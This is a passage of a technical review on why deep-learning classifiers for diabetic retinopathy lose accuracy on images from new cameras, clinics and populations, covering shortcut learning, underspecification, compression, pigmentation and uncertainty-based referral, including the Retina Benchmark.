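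Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) compared two CNNs and a transformer in *RETFound-enhanced community-based fundus disease screening*. They trained all three on Messidor-2, APTOS and IDRiD images, then tested them on photographs from community screening in Shanghai, where general practitioners or nurses often work without a darkened room or dilating drops.

| Network | Architecture | Sensitivity, public images | Sensitivity, Shanghai | Specificity, public images | Specificity, Shanghai |
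|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | CNN | 92.8% | 61.7% | 85.9% | 91.6% |
| EfficientNetB3 | CNN | 90.6% | 68.0% | 87.6% | 82.6% |
| RETFound | Transformer | 96.2% | 82.8% | 83.2% | 78.5% |

ResNet50 lost the most sensitivity but gained specificity, so part of its loss came from scores moving below the threshold. RETFound lost the least sensitivity, although it collapsed in Nouyed's test. One likely reason for the difference is that Zhang and colleagues adapted it with about 4,000 images from three collections, while Nouyed used 516 from a single camera. They also retrained it in a different way, so the comparison can't show whether the training data explains the difference.

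Some systems performed only very slightly worse on images from elsewhere. Dai, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *A deep learning system for detecting diabetic retinopathy across the disease spectrum*, built DeepDR from CNNs and trained it on 466,247 images from Shanghai. It combines features from a lesion detector with features from the whole photograph, so it falls between an image-based and a lesion-based system. The AUC for separating each grade from all the others averaged 0.955 on other Shanghai patients and 0.943 on 88,702 EyePACS images from the United States. For proliferative DR alone, it fell from 0.972 to 0.961.

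These AUCs are good evidence that DeepDR's ranking transferred across countries, but weaker evidence about its decisions in a new clinic. Dai and colleagues chose thresholds that maximised the sum of sensitivity and specificity, but did not state whether they chose them once in Shanghai or again for each dataset. If they did the latter, the reported sensitivities describe the best available threshold for each dataset rather than the one a clinic would have received.

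Smaller CNNs can also perform well on outside datasets. *From discarding to leveraging* reports tests of ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T after training on either the Chinese DDR collection or EyeQ, a part of Kaggle/EyePACS with quality labels. Their AUCs on IDRiD and DeepDRiD ranged from 0.85 to 0.92. The DeepDRiD test used 1,600 images, as Nouyed's did, so the fine-tuned RETFound's collapse there was not due to the collection being impossible to grade.

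In *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?*, Poyrazer, Yağcı and Erten (2026) kept the weights of three pre-trained networks fixed and trained a small classifier on each network's output, using APTOS images. All three had AUCs between 0.980 and 0.985 on APTOS. On Messidor-2, a widely used dataset, their AUCs ranged from 0.697 to 0.915.

| Study | Architecture | Training images for DR | AUC for referable DR on Messidor-2 |
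|---|---|---|---|
| Gulshan and colleagues | Inception-v3, ten CNNs | Private, United States and India | 0.990 |
| Poyrazer and colleagues | MedSigLIP, transformer | APTOS | 0.915 |
| Voets and colleagues | Inception-v3, ten CNNs | Kaggle/EyePACS | 0.853 |
| Boumeshed and colleagues | EfficientNet-B0, CNN | APTOS | 0.795 |
| Poyrazer and colleagues | EfficientNet-B0, CNN | APTOS | 0.745 |
| Poyrazer and colleagues | RETFound, transformer | APTOS | 0.697 |

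Difficult photographs alone don't explain the low scores in this table, because other classifiers ranked nearly the same images well. The scores also don't divide simply between CNNs and transformers. Google pre-trained MedSigLIP on many kinds of medical images together with text, and in Poyrazer's test it also received four times as many pixels per photograph as the other two networks. The extra pixels alone could matter, because the first sign of diabetic retinopathy is a tiny red dot.

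The amount of training data doesn't fully explain the differences either. DeepDR had a very large training set and maintained its performance, but the CNNs of Voets and colleagues also learned from tens of thousands of images and still lost a tenth of their AUC. On Messidor-2, the CNN of Boumeshed and colleagues reached a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.455, while another APTOS-trained system they cite, by Sheng and co-workers, reached 0.642. Both systems build on EfficientNet-B0 and had similar kappas on APTOS, but Sheng's added a high-resolution branch and thresholds adjusted on APTOS.

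### How much of the fall comes from the test set

CNNs can perform worse on outside images for reasons other than a new camera or population. Lo's study shows this with the reverse experiment. The table gives the mean AUC of the four CNNs for each combination.

| Training images | Tested on type 1 images | Tested on Kaggle images |
|---|---|---|
| Type 1 diabetes, Taiwan | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Kaggle/EyePACS | 0.87 | 0.74 |

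The networks trained on type 1 patients scored 0.31 lower on Kaggle images than on their own dataset. Networks trained on Kaggle images scored only 0.74 on Kaggle, 0.14 below what the type 1 networks scored on their own dataset. Roughly 0.14 of the fall therefore reflects a harder test set, and the other 0.17, still a large loss but only about half of the total, reflects training on different images.

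The Kaggle images were harder partly because Lo and colleagues removed photographs too poor to grade from the type 1 set but not from the Kaggle set. The type 1 patients were also younger, at 26 years old on average compared with about 55 for the EyePACS patients, so the Kaggle images probably included more cataracts and other diseases of age. The type of diabetes seems to matter little, since Kaggle-trained networks did almost as well on type 1 images as networks trained on type 1 images. A shortage of varied training examples better explains the remaining drop in performance. Only 79 of the type 1 patients had any DR, and roughly 35 of them were left for training after Lo and colleagues set aside images for testing and tuning.

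The way images are labelled can lower a classifier's score even when the classifier is right. Voets and colleagues used Messidor-2 grades that apply to the patient, taken from the worse eye, while their CNNs judged each photograph separately. A healthy eye therefore counted as diseased if the other eye had referable DR. In the grades that Poyrazer and colleagues used, about 9% of patients, some 80 people, had referable DR in only one eye. If their healthy eyes were counted as diseased along with the 457 eyes that had referable DR, a perfect classifier of single eyes would have a sensitivity of only about 85%. This estimate is rough because Voets used grades from a different source, but it makes the measured sensitivity of 81.8% much less alarming.

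Members of Google's team suggested to Voets and colleagues that these labels were a lesser cause. They thought the main cause was that a network trained only on Kaggle/EyePACS fits too closely to the cameras and patients in that collection, and said their own experiments had shown effects of about 10% in AUC. The observed gap of 0.098 is about that size, but this doesn't show that the cause is the same.

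Training labels can also be unreliable. Boumeshed and colleagues found 221 pairs of nearly identical photographs within the APTOS training images, and in 52 of them the two copies had different grades. Other copies appeared in both the training and test images, which could have inflated the kappa on APTOS. Removing them lowered it only from 0.873 to 0.866, so this leakage explains almost none of the fall to 0.455.

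**Severity mix** explains little of the lost sensitivity in Boumeshed's case. Moderate disease is usually harder to detect, and it makes up 76% of the referable images in Messidor-2 but 64% in the APTOS test set. The CNN missed 10 of 137 referable cases on APTOS. In the worst case for this comparison, all ten were severe cases, whose share also rises in Messidor-2. Reweighting the APTOS results to the Messidor-2 mix would then give a sensitivity of about 90%, against an observed 35%. The difference in grades can therefore account for only two or three of the 58 percentage points lost, though moderate cases may also have been subtler in one collection than in the other.

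The mix of disease severity can do more damage during training. A network trained mainly on advanced DR may never learn to recognise a few small haemorrhages, and reweighting its test results cannot reveal this. Abinash and Krishnamoorthy give a plausible explanation of this kind for QICAF-Net, but they did not test it by retraining the network with more moderate cases.

Image quality doesn't explain the fall in performance from APTOS to Messidor-2 well. When Boumeshed and colleagues measured 150 images from each collection at the same size, the Messidor-2 images were sharper. A network can do worse on better images if they look different from those it was trained on. Poor image quality is still a common explanation for poor results outside the laboratory, and it may well have contributed in Shanghai.

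**Preprocessing**, the software steps that prepare a photograph for the network, can greatly reduce a network's performance even when the patients and camera stay the same. An earlier version of Boumeshed's program enhanced the contrast of APTOS images but skipped this step for Messidor-2. When the team repeated the mistake on purpose, with the same network and photographs, sensitivity on Messidor-2 dropped from 35.0% to 21.9% and kappa from 0.455 to 0.326. Swapping the red and blue channels was worse, with a kappa of only 0.700 on APTOS and 0.074, close to chance, on Messidor-2. A clinic that saw such a result might wrongly suspect its camera or its patients.

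## Experiments on cameras, training runs and image cues

Tests across hospitals and countries change several things at once. Controlled experiments narrow down the cause of a failure by changing one thing and holding the rest fixed. The simplest experiment varies only the randomness in training.

### Ten networks that differed only by chance

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained ten Inception-V4 CNNs to detect DR in photographs from EyePACS and Indian eye hospitals. All ten started from a network pre-trained on ImageNet and learned from the same retinal photographs. They differed only in the random seed, a number that sets the starting values of the weights not carried over from pre-training. The training photographs came from four types of camera, and the team then tested the networks on photographs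 from a fifth.

The AUCs of the ten networks varied more on the fifth camera than on the ordinary test set. AUCs are noisier on small test sets, and the fifth camera supplied only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary set. After allowing for this, D'Amour and colleagues found a one-sided p-value of 0.007, so noise alone would rarely produce so large a difference. They plotted each AUC as a deviation from the average of the ten, in units of the spread on the ordinary test set, so the plot shows how much the AUCs varied but not how low any of them fell.

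The networks also differed in calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. If a well-calibrated classifier gives 100 patients a probability of 0.7, about 70 of them have the disease. D'Amour and colleagues compared two of the ten networks and found that their calibration curves were nearly identical for each of the four familiar cameras but markedly different for the fifth. Two such networks could rank patients equally well and still need different thresholds in the new clinic, and the developer could not learn this from the original test.

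D'Amour and colleagues call this problem underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many networks that perform equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data but behave differently on data from other sources. *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) describes the DR system as a research precursor to a medical application, so the result does not concern a product in use. But the training procedure was ordinary, and most of the classifiers in this report were trained in a similar way.

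The same team trained fifty ResNet-50 CNNs on everyday photographs, again changing only the seed. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on normal photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions. A network's accuracy on normal photographs barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones. The effect of the seed isn't always this strong. In *Cracks in Embeddings*, a 2026 study of chest X-rays, the standard deviation of the AUC over three seeds ranged from 0.001 or less for two pre-trained models to 0.014 for another.

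Yip, Lim and colleagues (2020), in *Technical and imaging factors influencing performance of deep learning systems*, tested three CNNs (VGGNet, ResNet and DenseNet) on photographs from Singapore's screening programme. The AUCs were between 0.936 and 0.941, and they concluded that the choice of network does not affect performance. However, all the training and test photographs came from one camera model. Ten networks of a single design also performed similarly on familiar cameras, so similar AUCs here do not show how the three designs would compare on an unfamiliar camera.

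### A lesion signal and a camera cue

A small invented example shows how networks can agree in training and diverge afterwards. Suppose a network uses two signals. *L* is 1 if the photograph shows lesions and 0 if it doesn't. *C* is 1 if the photograph has the colour tint of one particular camera and 0 otherwise. All the diseased eyes in the training set come from a specialist clinic that uses this camera, and all the healthy eyes come from a screening van with another, so *L* and *C* always agree. The network's score is

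$$s = aL + (1-a)C$$

where *a* is the weight on lesions, between 0 and 1. Because *L* equals *C* on every training image, the score equals *L* whatever the value of *a*. A network that uses only lesions makes no errors, and neither does one that uses only the tint, or any mixture of the two. Training has no reason to prefer one value of *a*, so the value it reaches depends on where the weights started. A test on held-out images from the same two places can't tell the networks apart either.

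Suppose a new clinic buys a camera that adds no tint. *C* is then 0 for every eye, so the score becomes *aL*. A diseased eye scores *a*, which can be anything from 0 to 1. The table also includes a camera that tints every picture and a clinic where the tint appears only in pictures of healthy eyes. Each cell gives the score of a diseased eye, followed by the score of a healthy eye.

| Weight on lesions, *a* | Training clinics | No tint | Tint on every image | Tint on healthy eyes only |
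|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.0, 0.0 | 0.9, 0.0 | 1.0, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 1.0, 0.0 | 0.6, 0.0 | 1.0, 0.4 | 0.6, 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 1.0, 0.0 | 0.3, 0.0 | 1.0, 0.7 | 0.3, 0.7 |
| 0.0 | 1.0, 0.0 | 0.0, 0.0 | 1.0, 1.0 | 0.0, 1.0 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the network with *a* = 0.3 misses every diseased patient in the clinic without the tint and refers every healthy patient in the clinic where all images have it. Its AUC is still 1 in both clinics, so changing the threshold would correct these errors. In a clinic where only healthy eyes have the tint, its AUC is 0 and no threshold helps. External tests have produced both kinds of collapse, with some networks missing disease (QICAF-Net detected no DR) and others referring healthy patients, but nobody has traced either kind to a tint.

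In this example the lesions alone are enough for a perfect score, so a good solution exists but training fails to select it. The problem is worse when the cue is more reliable than the lesion signal. Suppose the network can recognise lesions in only 90% of diseased training images, because microaneurysms are faint, while the tint matches the label in 95%. The network must then use the tint to reach the lowest training error, and every seed will produce a network that does so. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure. They cite a skin cancer CNN, studied by Winkler and co-workers, that relied heavily on the ink surgeons had used to mark suspicious lesions.

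A purely structural failure would affect identically trained networks in much the same way. The divergence among the ten DR networks therefore points to underspecification, though there could be a structural failure as well. The experiment does not show which features the networks weighted differently, and a colour tint is only one possibility.

### Do networks use such cues?

**Shortcut learning** means learning a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease. The network must be able to detect the cue.

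Cameras leave detectable traces in photographs. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, a 2025 study of everyday photographs, covered the central 95% of each picture and passed the rest through pre-trained networks, including transformers. A linear classifier using the networks' output could still predict how the camera had taken the picture, with accuracy well above chance. Retinal photographs probably carry similar traces, since retinal cameras also differ in their lenses and image-processing software.

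Camera type could plausibly also correlate with the label. In *Disentangling representations of retinal images with generative models*, which uses EyePACS photographs from 14 classes of camera, Müller, Koch and colleagues (2024) warn that camera type often varies with patient characteristics in large collections. In their example, two hospitals use different cameras and treat different ethnic groups, so a network could infer ethnicity more easily from the picture's hue than from anatomy. *CauDR* (2023) raises the same concern about cameras and DR grades, and suggests photographing a fixed group of patients with every available device. Each patient's grade would then be the same on every camera, so the camera couldn't predict it.

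Researchers can test whether a network will take a shortcut by adding one to its training photographs. *Look at What Matters* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added visual markers that matched the severity of DR. They then tested grading networks on photographs with the same pairing and with the pairing reversed. When the marker was in the corner of the picture, outside the retina, reversing the pairing lowered quadratic weighted kappa by 0.157 to 0.220 for ordinary training and for one specialised method. The retinas were the same in both tests, so the marker must have caused the loss.

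A third method, which masked out everything beyond the retina, changed by no more than 0.001. But when the marker lay inside the retinal area, reversal harmed all the methods. Cropping the border therefore removes only the cues in the border, and would leave a tint or a bright reflection on the retina.

Ordinary tuning doesn't solve the problem either. *In-hoc Concept Representations to Regularise Deep Learning in Medical Imaging* (2025) reports a similar experiment with markers on APTOS photographs. Choosing training settings on validation images that contained the same markers barely improved robustness, because the settings that produced models reliant on the marker scored best. Developers who validate only on images from the training clinics have the same problem without knowing it.

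Planted markers are easy to see and match the label more closely than most real cues would. These experiments show that networks use a shortcut when one is available, but they do not show that the public DR datasets contain a shortcut as strong as the planted ones.

### From one camera to another

*From Canon to Nikon* (Tang, 2026) compared two real cameras. The photographs came from 8,524 patients at three eye clinics in São Paulo. About 65% were taken with a Canon CR-2 and the rest with a Nikon NF5050. Tang passed them through RETFound-Green, a transformer pre-trained on 75,000 retinal photographs, without changing its weights. Tang then trained five kinds of simple classifier on the output for 12 tasks and four image sizes, giving 240 combinations. Tang trained each classifier on Canon photographs only and tested it on photographs from both cameras.

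The table shows selected tasks. The Canon and Nikon columns give results for the combination that did best in validation on Canon images, and the last column gives the range of changes over all 20 combinations for that task.

| Task | Measure | Canon | Nikon | Change from Canon to Nikon, all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any DR | AUC | 0.940 | 0.946 | −0.023 to +0.019 |
| Macular oedema | AUC | 0.952 | 0.952 | −0.006 to +0.087 |
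| Haemorrhage | AUC | 0.804 | 0.569 | −0.235 to +0.039 |
| Hypertensive retinopathy | AUC | 0.864 | 0.690 | −0.276 to −0.099 |
| Five-grade DR staging | Kappa | 0.692 | 0.527 | −0.240 to +0.119 |

Detection of DR remained good under every combination of image size and classifier, but the loss for hypertensive retinopathy, retinal damage from high blood pressure, also persisted throughout. The loss for haemorrhage is less certain. Tang describes it as consistent, with confidence intervals that do not overlap, but the intervals for the combination in the table do overlap, running from 0.670 to 0.891 on Canon and from 0.451 to 0.716 on Nikon. With a random forest, which averages many decision trees, the AUC for haemorrhage fell only from 0.785 to 0.749 at the smallest image size.

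Staging depended even more on the classifier. At 392 by 392 pixels, gradient boosting, another method built on decision trees, reached a kappa of 0.692 on Canon images, and a support vector machine, which separates classes with a boundary, reached 0.635, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. On Nikon images, gradient boosting fell to 0.527 while the support vector machine rose to 0.705. Tang concludes that the choice of classifier matters less than the camera, but in staging the classifier determined whether kappa fell on the new camera. Choosing the classifier with the higher kappa on Canon images would have meant choosing the one that did worse on Nikon images. D'Amour found a similar effect from changing the random seed.

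The two cameras were used on different patients, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the camera. Specialists judged 18.6% of Nikon images inadequate, compared with 8.8% of Canon images. Most of the difference came from poor framing of the retina, while focus was slightly better in the Nikon images. Tang acknowledges that the data cannot fully separate the effect of the camera from that of image quality.

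Photographing the same eyes with two cameras avoids the first of these problems. Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing AI-based diabetic retinopathy diagnosis through universal cross-camera image adaptation*, did this with 367 patients at an Indian eye hospital, using a desktop Topcon camera and a portable one from Optain Health. Their CNN, an InceptionNeXt-T, was trained on more than 200,000 EyePACS photographs. Without image adaptation, its accuracy was 77.8% on the desktop camera and 75.9% on the portable one, a difference of about 11 images in 555. The CNN wrongly graded more healthy eyes as moderate DR in the portable camera's images.

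This is the cleanest comparison of cameras, and it found only a small effect. But Joseph and colleagues analysed only the pairs in which both photographs were gradable, which left out 177 of 732. If the portable camera produces more unreadable pictures, the analysis doesn't count them against it. At least one author was affiliated with Optain Health.

Other comparisons have found larger differences. Tang cites work by Han and co-workers in which performance at detecting referable DR ranged from 0.818 to 0.978 across camera models. *Comparative Analysis of AI and Ophthalmologist Grading in Diabetic Retinopathy Detection* reports results for one AI system on four cameras, with about 190 cases each. Sensitivity for more than mild DR was at least 93% on all four, but specificity was 86% on the Topcon, 87% on the Canon, 99% on the Zeiss and 100% on the Crystal Vue. The paper describes the system's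 accuracy as consistent, but at these specificities a clinic with the Topcon would send about one in seven patients without referable disease to a specialist, while a clinic with the Crystal Vue would send almost none.

### How a photograph can cause an error

A camera and its software can alter a picture in several ways, and the evidence for each varies greatly.

**Compression** has the best evidence. Yip and colleagues compressed 71,896 photographs from Singapore, averaging 350 kilobytes each, to four smaller file sizes. They ran the originals and the compressed copies through the same VGGNet CNN with the same referral threshold.

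| Average file size | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 KB | 0.936 | 90.5% | 91.9% |
| 300 KB | 0.921 | 85.9% | 92.5% |
| 250 KB | 0.900 | 83.5% | 88.8% |
| 200 KB | 0.896 | 85.6% | 85.3% |
| 150 KB | 0.891 | 90.5% | 72.4% |

Mild compression mainly caused missed disease, while heavy compression caused false alarms. At 150 KB, sensitivity was back at its original level, but the number of eyes wrongly referred had risen from about 2,800 to about 9,500. A clinic that monitored only sensitivity would therefore see no problem at the worst setting. The AUC fell by only 0.045 over the whole range of compression, which greatly understates the damage. Yip and colleagues suggest that compression first erases the detail that separates a haemorrhage from its background, and later creates blocky patterns that look like lesions. This explanation fits the results well.

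Shrinking a photograph also removes detail. A microaneurysm is only a few pixels wide when the image is 512 pixels across, and less than half that width at 224. Yip and colleagues summarise an experiment by Sahlsten and co-workers, who trained on the same 24,806 Finnish photographs at several sizes. The AUC rose from 0.961 at 256 pixels across to 0.979 at 512 and 0.987 at 2,095, which means the share of patient pairs ranked in the wrong order fell from 3.9% to 1.3%. Tang's results suggest that enlarging the input helps only up to a point when the network's weights are fixed. Logistic regression's AUC for any DR on Canon images rose from 0.893 at 224 pixels to 0.933 at 392, the size used in pre-training, and hardly changed at larger sizes.

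**Field of view** can cause a miss even if the network reads the image correctly, because the lesion may lie outside the picture. In a dataset of African American patients, Yip's CNN had a sensitivity of 90.0% with seven views of each eye, 82.6% with two and 78.4% with one. Yip and colleagues note that having more images per eye could improve the result regardless of the area covered.

**Clouding of the lens** scatters light and lowers contrast. Yip's CNN reached an AUC of 0.918 in eyes with an artificial lens after cataract surgery and 0.833 in eyes with their natural lens. The two groups contained different eyes, and not every natural lens was cloudy, so this comparison is weaker than the one on compression.

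For **blur and exposure**, the clearest experiments used everyday photographs. D'Amour's fifty ResNet-50 networks had a mean accuracy of 75.9% on normal pictures, which fell under the strongest artificial changes to 60.7% with altered brightness, 10.0% with motion blur and 9.1% with altered contrast. These changes were not tuned to mislead a network, unlike the exposure changes that Cheng and colleagues applied to retinal photographs. The figures do not measure whether blur causes missed DR, though it is reasonable to expect that it does, by hiding microaneurysms.

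In *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024) trained a ResNet-50 CNN on 78,126 retinal photographs from EyePACS and compared its results by image quality. Sensitivity for referable DR was 67% on excellent images and 66% on good and adequate ones, while specificity fell from 99% to 97%. Quality therefore made little difference to detection among gradable images, but the comparison left out images too poor to grade, where the effect would presumably be largest.

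**Colour cast** as a cause of these failures is still mostly a hypothesis. Tang suggests that the labels for haemorrhage and hypertensive retinopathy are more sensitive to a camera's colour and optics, but did not test this by correcting the colours. Boumeshed swapped the red and blue channels and showed that a CNN can depend heavily on colour, but no working camera makes such a change. A decisive test would add one camera's measured tint to another camera's photographs and change nothing else.

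### Pigmentation, age and missing data

A microaneurysm is visible only by contrast with the retina around it. *An Automated Detection System for Microaneurysms* lists factors that change this background, including pigment in the retina and the layer beneath it, pupil size, uneven lighting, cataract and the camera. A classifier could therefore do worse for one group of patients because their lesions are harder to see, or because its training set had too few retinas like theirs. More training images would solve the second problem but might not solve the first.

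Koch and colleagues found large differences in sensitivity between self-reported ethnic groups. The table shows these differences alongside the number of training images.

| Group | Training images | Sensitivity for referable DR | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latin American | 54,011 | 66% | 98% |
| White | 8,648 | 54% | 99% |
| African descent | 6,057 | 63% | 98% |
| Asian | 4,362 | 60% | 98% |
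| Indian | 3,675 | 79% | 96% |
| Multi-racial | 769 | 66% | 97% |
| Native American | 604 | 50% | 96% |

Sensitivity did not consistently rise with the number of training images, so a shortage of data does not explain the overall pattern. Native American patients supplied the fewest images and had the lowest sensitivity. But sensitivity was highest for Indian patients, who supplied fewer than half as many images as White patients, and it was the same for multi-racial patients as for Latin American patients, who supplied seventy times as many. The Native American figure is also imprecise. The reported accuracies imply only about 45 referable images in that test group, so the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 65%.

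Differences in disease may explain part of the pattern. By the same calculation, roughly a third of the Indian patients' test images showed referable DR, compared with about 9% of the White patients' images. A group with that much disease probably has more advanced cases, which are easier to detect. Indian patients also tied for the lowest specificity, which would be expected if the CNN generally gave them higher scores. Neither explanation requires a biological difference in how DR looks.

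Results that Yip and colleagues collected from an earlier study by Ting and co-workers are even harder to explain by missing data. Ting and co-workers trained their system only on data from Singapore's screening programme, yet its AUC was 0.889 for Malay, 0.917 for Indian and 0.919 for Chinese patients, compared with 0.983 for White patients and 0.980 for African Americans. Yip and colleagues conclude that ethnicity does not affect performance. This is somewhat stronger than the results justify, since the groups came from separate studies and differences in image quality, severity or grading could hide any effect of ethnicity.

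Ethnicity is a poor stand-in for pigmentation, which varies within every group. *Machine learning derived retinal pigment score from ophthalmic imaging* describes a way to measure pigmentation from a retinal photograph. Researchers could use this score to compare light and dark retinas within one ethnic group, clinic and camera, then retrain the classifier with more images of dark retinas and test it on the same patients. If the accuracy gap closed, the likely cause would be a shortage of dark retinas in the original training data. If it remained after both were equally represented, images of dark retinas would probably be harder to read. Fewer than 20% of public retinal datasets record characteristics such as age, sex or ethnicity, so most cannot support even simpler comparisons between groups.

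There is less evidence on age. *A Global Review of Publicly Available Datasets Containing Fundus Images* notes that, apart from background pigmentation, the effects of age, sex and race on the features of a fundus photograph are not well known. In Yip's comparison of lenses, the CNN did better on the eyes of people who had had cataract surgery, even though they tend to be older. This suggests indirectly that clouding of the lens, which surgery can remove, matters more than age itself.

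### What attribution maps can prove

An attribution map colours each part of a photograph by how much it contributed to the classifier's score. Yip and colleagues used integrated gradients, which changes a reference image, often a black one, step by step into the real photograph. At each step it measures how strongly the score responds to each pixel value, then adds up the responses. In one example, their CNN correctly classified a healthy eye as negative at 350 KB but as positive at 150 KB. The map of the compressed version highlighted blocky patches that the original did not have.

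The compression experiment had already shown that smaller files cause errors, because nothing else changed. The map suggests how the error arose in one eye. On its own it would be much weaker evidence, since it shows where the score is sensitive but not what the network responded to there. The network might have responded to the shape, colour or edge sharpness of a highlighted haemorrhage.

Maps are particularly bad at revealing cues that cover the whole picture. Suppose the score from the earlier example is 0.3*L* + 0.7*C*, so the network relies mainly on the tint, and the lesion covers 25 pixels, or 75 inputs, in a photograph of 512 by 512 pixels. A map that divides each contribution evenly among its inputs gives each lesion input 0.3/75 = 0.004. It spreads the tint's larger contribution over all 786,432 inputs, so each gets less than 0.000001. The lesion appears more than 4,000 times brighter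 than the rest of the retina, and a clinician would conclude that the network relied mainly on the lesion.

A stronger test is to remove the suspected cue and measure the result. In *Mask of truth* (2024), models trained on whole chest X-rays did better on images with the lungs covered than on images that showed only the lungs, so they must have used information from outside the lungs. The same approach applied to glaucoma detection in fundus photographs gave results closer to those expected of models without shortcuts.

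Masking is an imperfect test because the mask also changes the image. A black disc over the optic nerve hides the nerve but still shows its size, which differs between populations and can become a cue. Tests that use a planted marker or a second photograph of the same eye avoid this problem, but the researcher must already suspect a particular cue to use them.

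## Tests of whether classifiers flag their own errors

Selective referral means passing the cases a model is least certain about to a human grader instead of acting on the model's predictions. Unfamiliar cameras and learned shortcuts would do less harm if a classifier could identify its own unreliable predictions, because a human would grade those cases.

Suppose a classifier makes 100 errors on 1,000 images, and graders have time to read 200 of the images. If they read the 200 with the least certain predictions, the benefit depends on how many of the 100 errors are among them.

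| Errors among the 200 referred images | Errors among the other 800 | Remaining error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 2.5% |
| 20, as expected from a random choice | 80 | 10% |
| 0 | 100 | 12.5% |

In the last row, referral raises the error rate of the automated predictions from 10% to 12.5%, because the graders receive only images the classifier already had right. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a review, adds that reporting only the improved accuracy after referral leaves out the burden on clinicians.

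An error rate also counts missed disease and false alarms equally. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) points out that a missed case of sight-threatening DR can have irreversible consequences, while a false positive leads only to a follow-up examination. Patients the classifier labels as diseased will see a specialist anyway, so it is most important that referral catches the missed cases.

### Measuring uncertainty

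The usual measure of uncertainty is predictive entropy. If *p* is the predicted probability of referable DR, the entropy is

$$H = -p \ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

The entropy of a network's score, *p*, is highest, at 0.69, when *p* is 0.5, and falls to 0.33 at 0.9 and 0.06 at 0.99. For a single network, entropy adds no information to the score, since it depends only on how far the score is from 0.5. If a new camera lowers a diseased eye's score from 0.90 to 0.02, the prediction becomes wrong and its entropy falls from 0.33 to 0.10, so the system becomes less likely to refer the patient.

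Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the image itself, such as a blurred photograph that may be ambiguous no matter how many examples the network has learned from. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of relevant training data, which may cause networks trained on the same photographs to disagree.

Comparing networks can separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. If two networks both give a blurred photograph a probability of 0.5, the entropy of their average prediction is 0.69, and so is the average of their separate entropies. The difference is zero, so all the uncertainty is aleatoric. If one network gives a photograph from an unfamiliar camera 0.05 and the other gives it 0.95, their average is again 0.5, with an entropy of 0.69, but each network's own entropy is only 0.20. The difference of 0.49 is the epistemic part.

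This method fails if both networks give a diseased eye a 0.05 probability of disease, because both kinds of uncertainty are then low. Networks that have learned the same shortcut could easily agree on such a wrong answer.

Researchers usually test selective referral in four steps:

1. They run the classifier on a test set and calculate the uncertainty of each prediction.
2. They rank the photographs from most to least uncertain.
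3. They remove a fixed share from the top of the list, such as 20%, as if a human had taken over those cases.
4. They measure accuracy or AUC on the remaining photographs, then repeat the test with other shares.

If a classifier's uncertainty tracks its errors, referring a larger share of patients, most uncertain first, improves its performance on the rest. A clinic sees patients one at a time, so it can't rank them all by uncertainty first and must set a threshold in advance. With that threshold fixed, a new camera could change how many patients the system refers as well as which ones.

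### The Retina Benchmark

*Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2021) introduced the Retina Benchmark, the main test of selective referral under shift. Its networks are all ResNet-50 CNNs trained to detect moderate or worse DR. For the change-of-country test, the team trained the networks on 35,126 EyePACS photographs from the United States and tested them on 42,670 other EyePACS photographs and 2,929 APTOS photographs from India. For the change-of-severity test, the team trained them only on photographs of eyes with at most moderate DR and tested them on 3,524 photographs of severe or proliferative DR.

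Band and colleagues compared an ordinary network with six methods that combine several predictions for each photograph:

- A deep ensemble averages three networks trained with different random seeds.
- Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of one network and averages five runs.
- Mean-field variational inference learns a mean and a spread for every weight, then draws new weights for each run.
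- Radial variational inference is similar, but draws the weights in a way that makes training less noisy.
- The rank-1 method limits the randomness to a few vectors that rescale fixed weights.
- Function-space variational inference applies its prior assumptions to the network's outputs instead of its weights.

All the methods except the deep ensemble are Bayesian or approximately Bayesian, meaning that they treat the network's weights as uncertain. The table shows results for the change of country, and each column heading gives the percentage of photographs referred.

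| Method | EyePACS AUC, 0% | EyePACS AUC, 70% | APTOS AUC, 0% | APTOS AUC, 50% | APTOS AUC, 70% | APTOS accuracy, 0% | APTOS accuracy, 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.874 | 0.949 | 0.922 | 0.801 | 0.554 | 86.2% | 85.4% |
| Deep ensemble | 0.903 | 0.950 | 0.942 | 0.912 | 0.674 | 87.5% | 90.1% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.914 | 0.974 | 0.940 | 0.874 | 0.653 | 86.8% | 88.2% |
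| Mean-field | 0.833 | 0.882 | 0.914 | 0.938 | 0.930 | 84.1% | 92.7% |
| Radial | 0.832 | 0.912 | 0.907 | 0.820 | 0.664 | 71.8% | 85.9% |
| Rank-1 | 0.856 | 0.909 | 0.925 | 0.901 | 0.751 | 86.2% | 89.5% |
| Function-space | 0.885 | 0.943 | 0.941 | 0.906 | 0.772 | 87.6% | 89.8% |

On EyePACS, referral improved every method. Accuracy with Monte Carlo dropout rose from 90.9% to 98.1% after the team removed the 70% of photographs with the least certain predictions.

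Before any referral, every method also had a higher AUC on the Indian photographs (APTOS) than on the American ones (EyePACS). Almost all of them met the British National Health Service's minimum of 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity on APTOS, while only the dropout methods met it on EyePACS. These results alone would lead a developer to conclude that the networks had transferred well, but referral lowered the AUC of the deep ensemble and of all single-network methods except mean-field.

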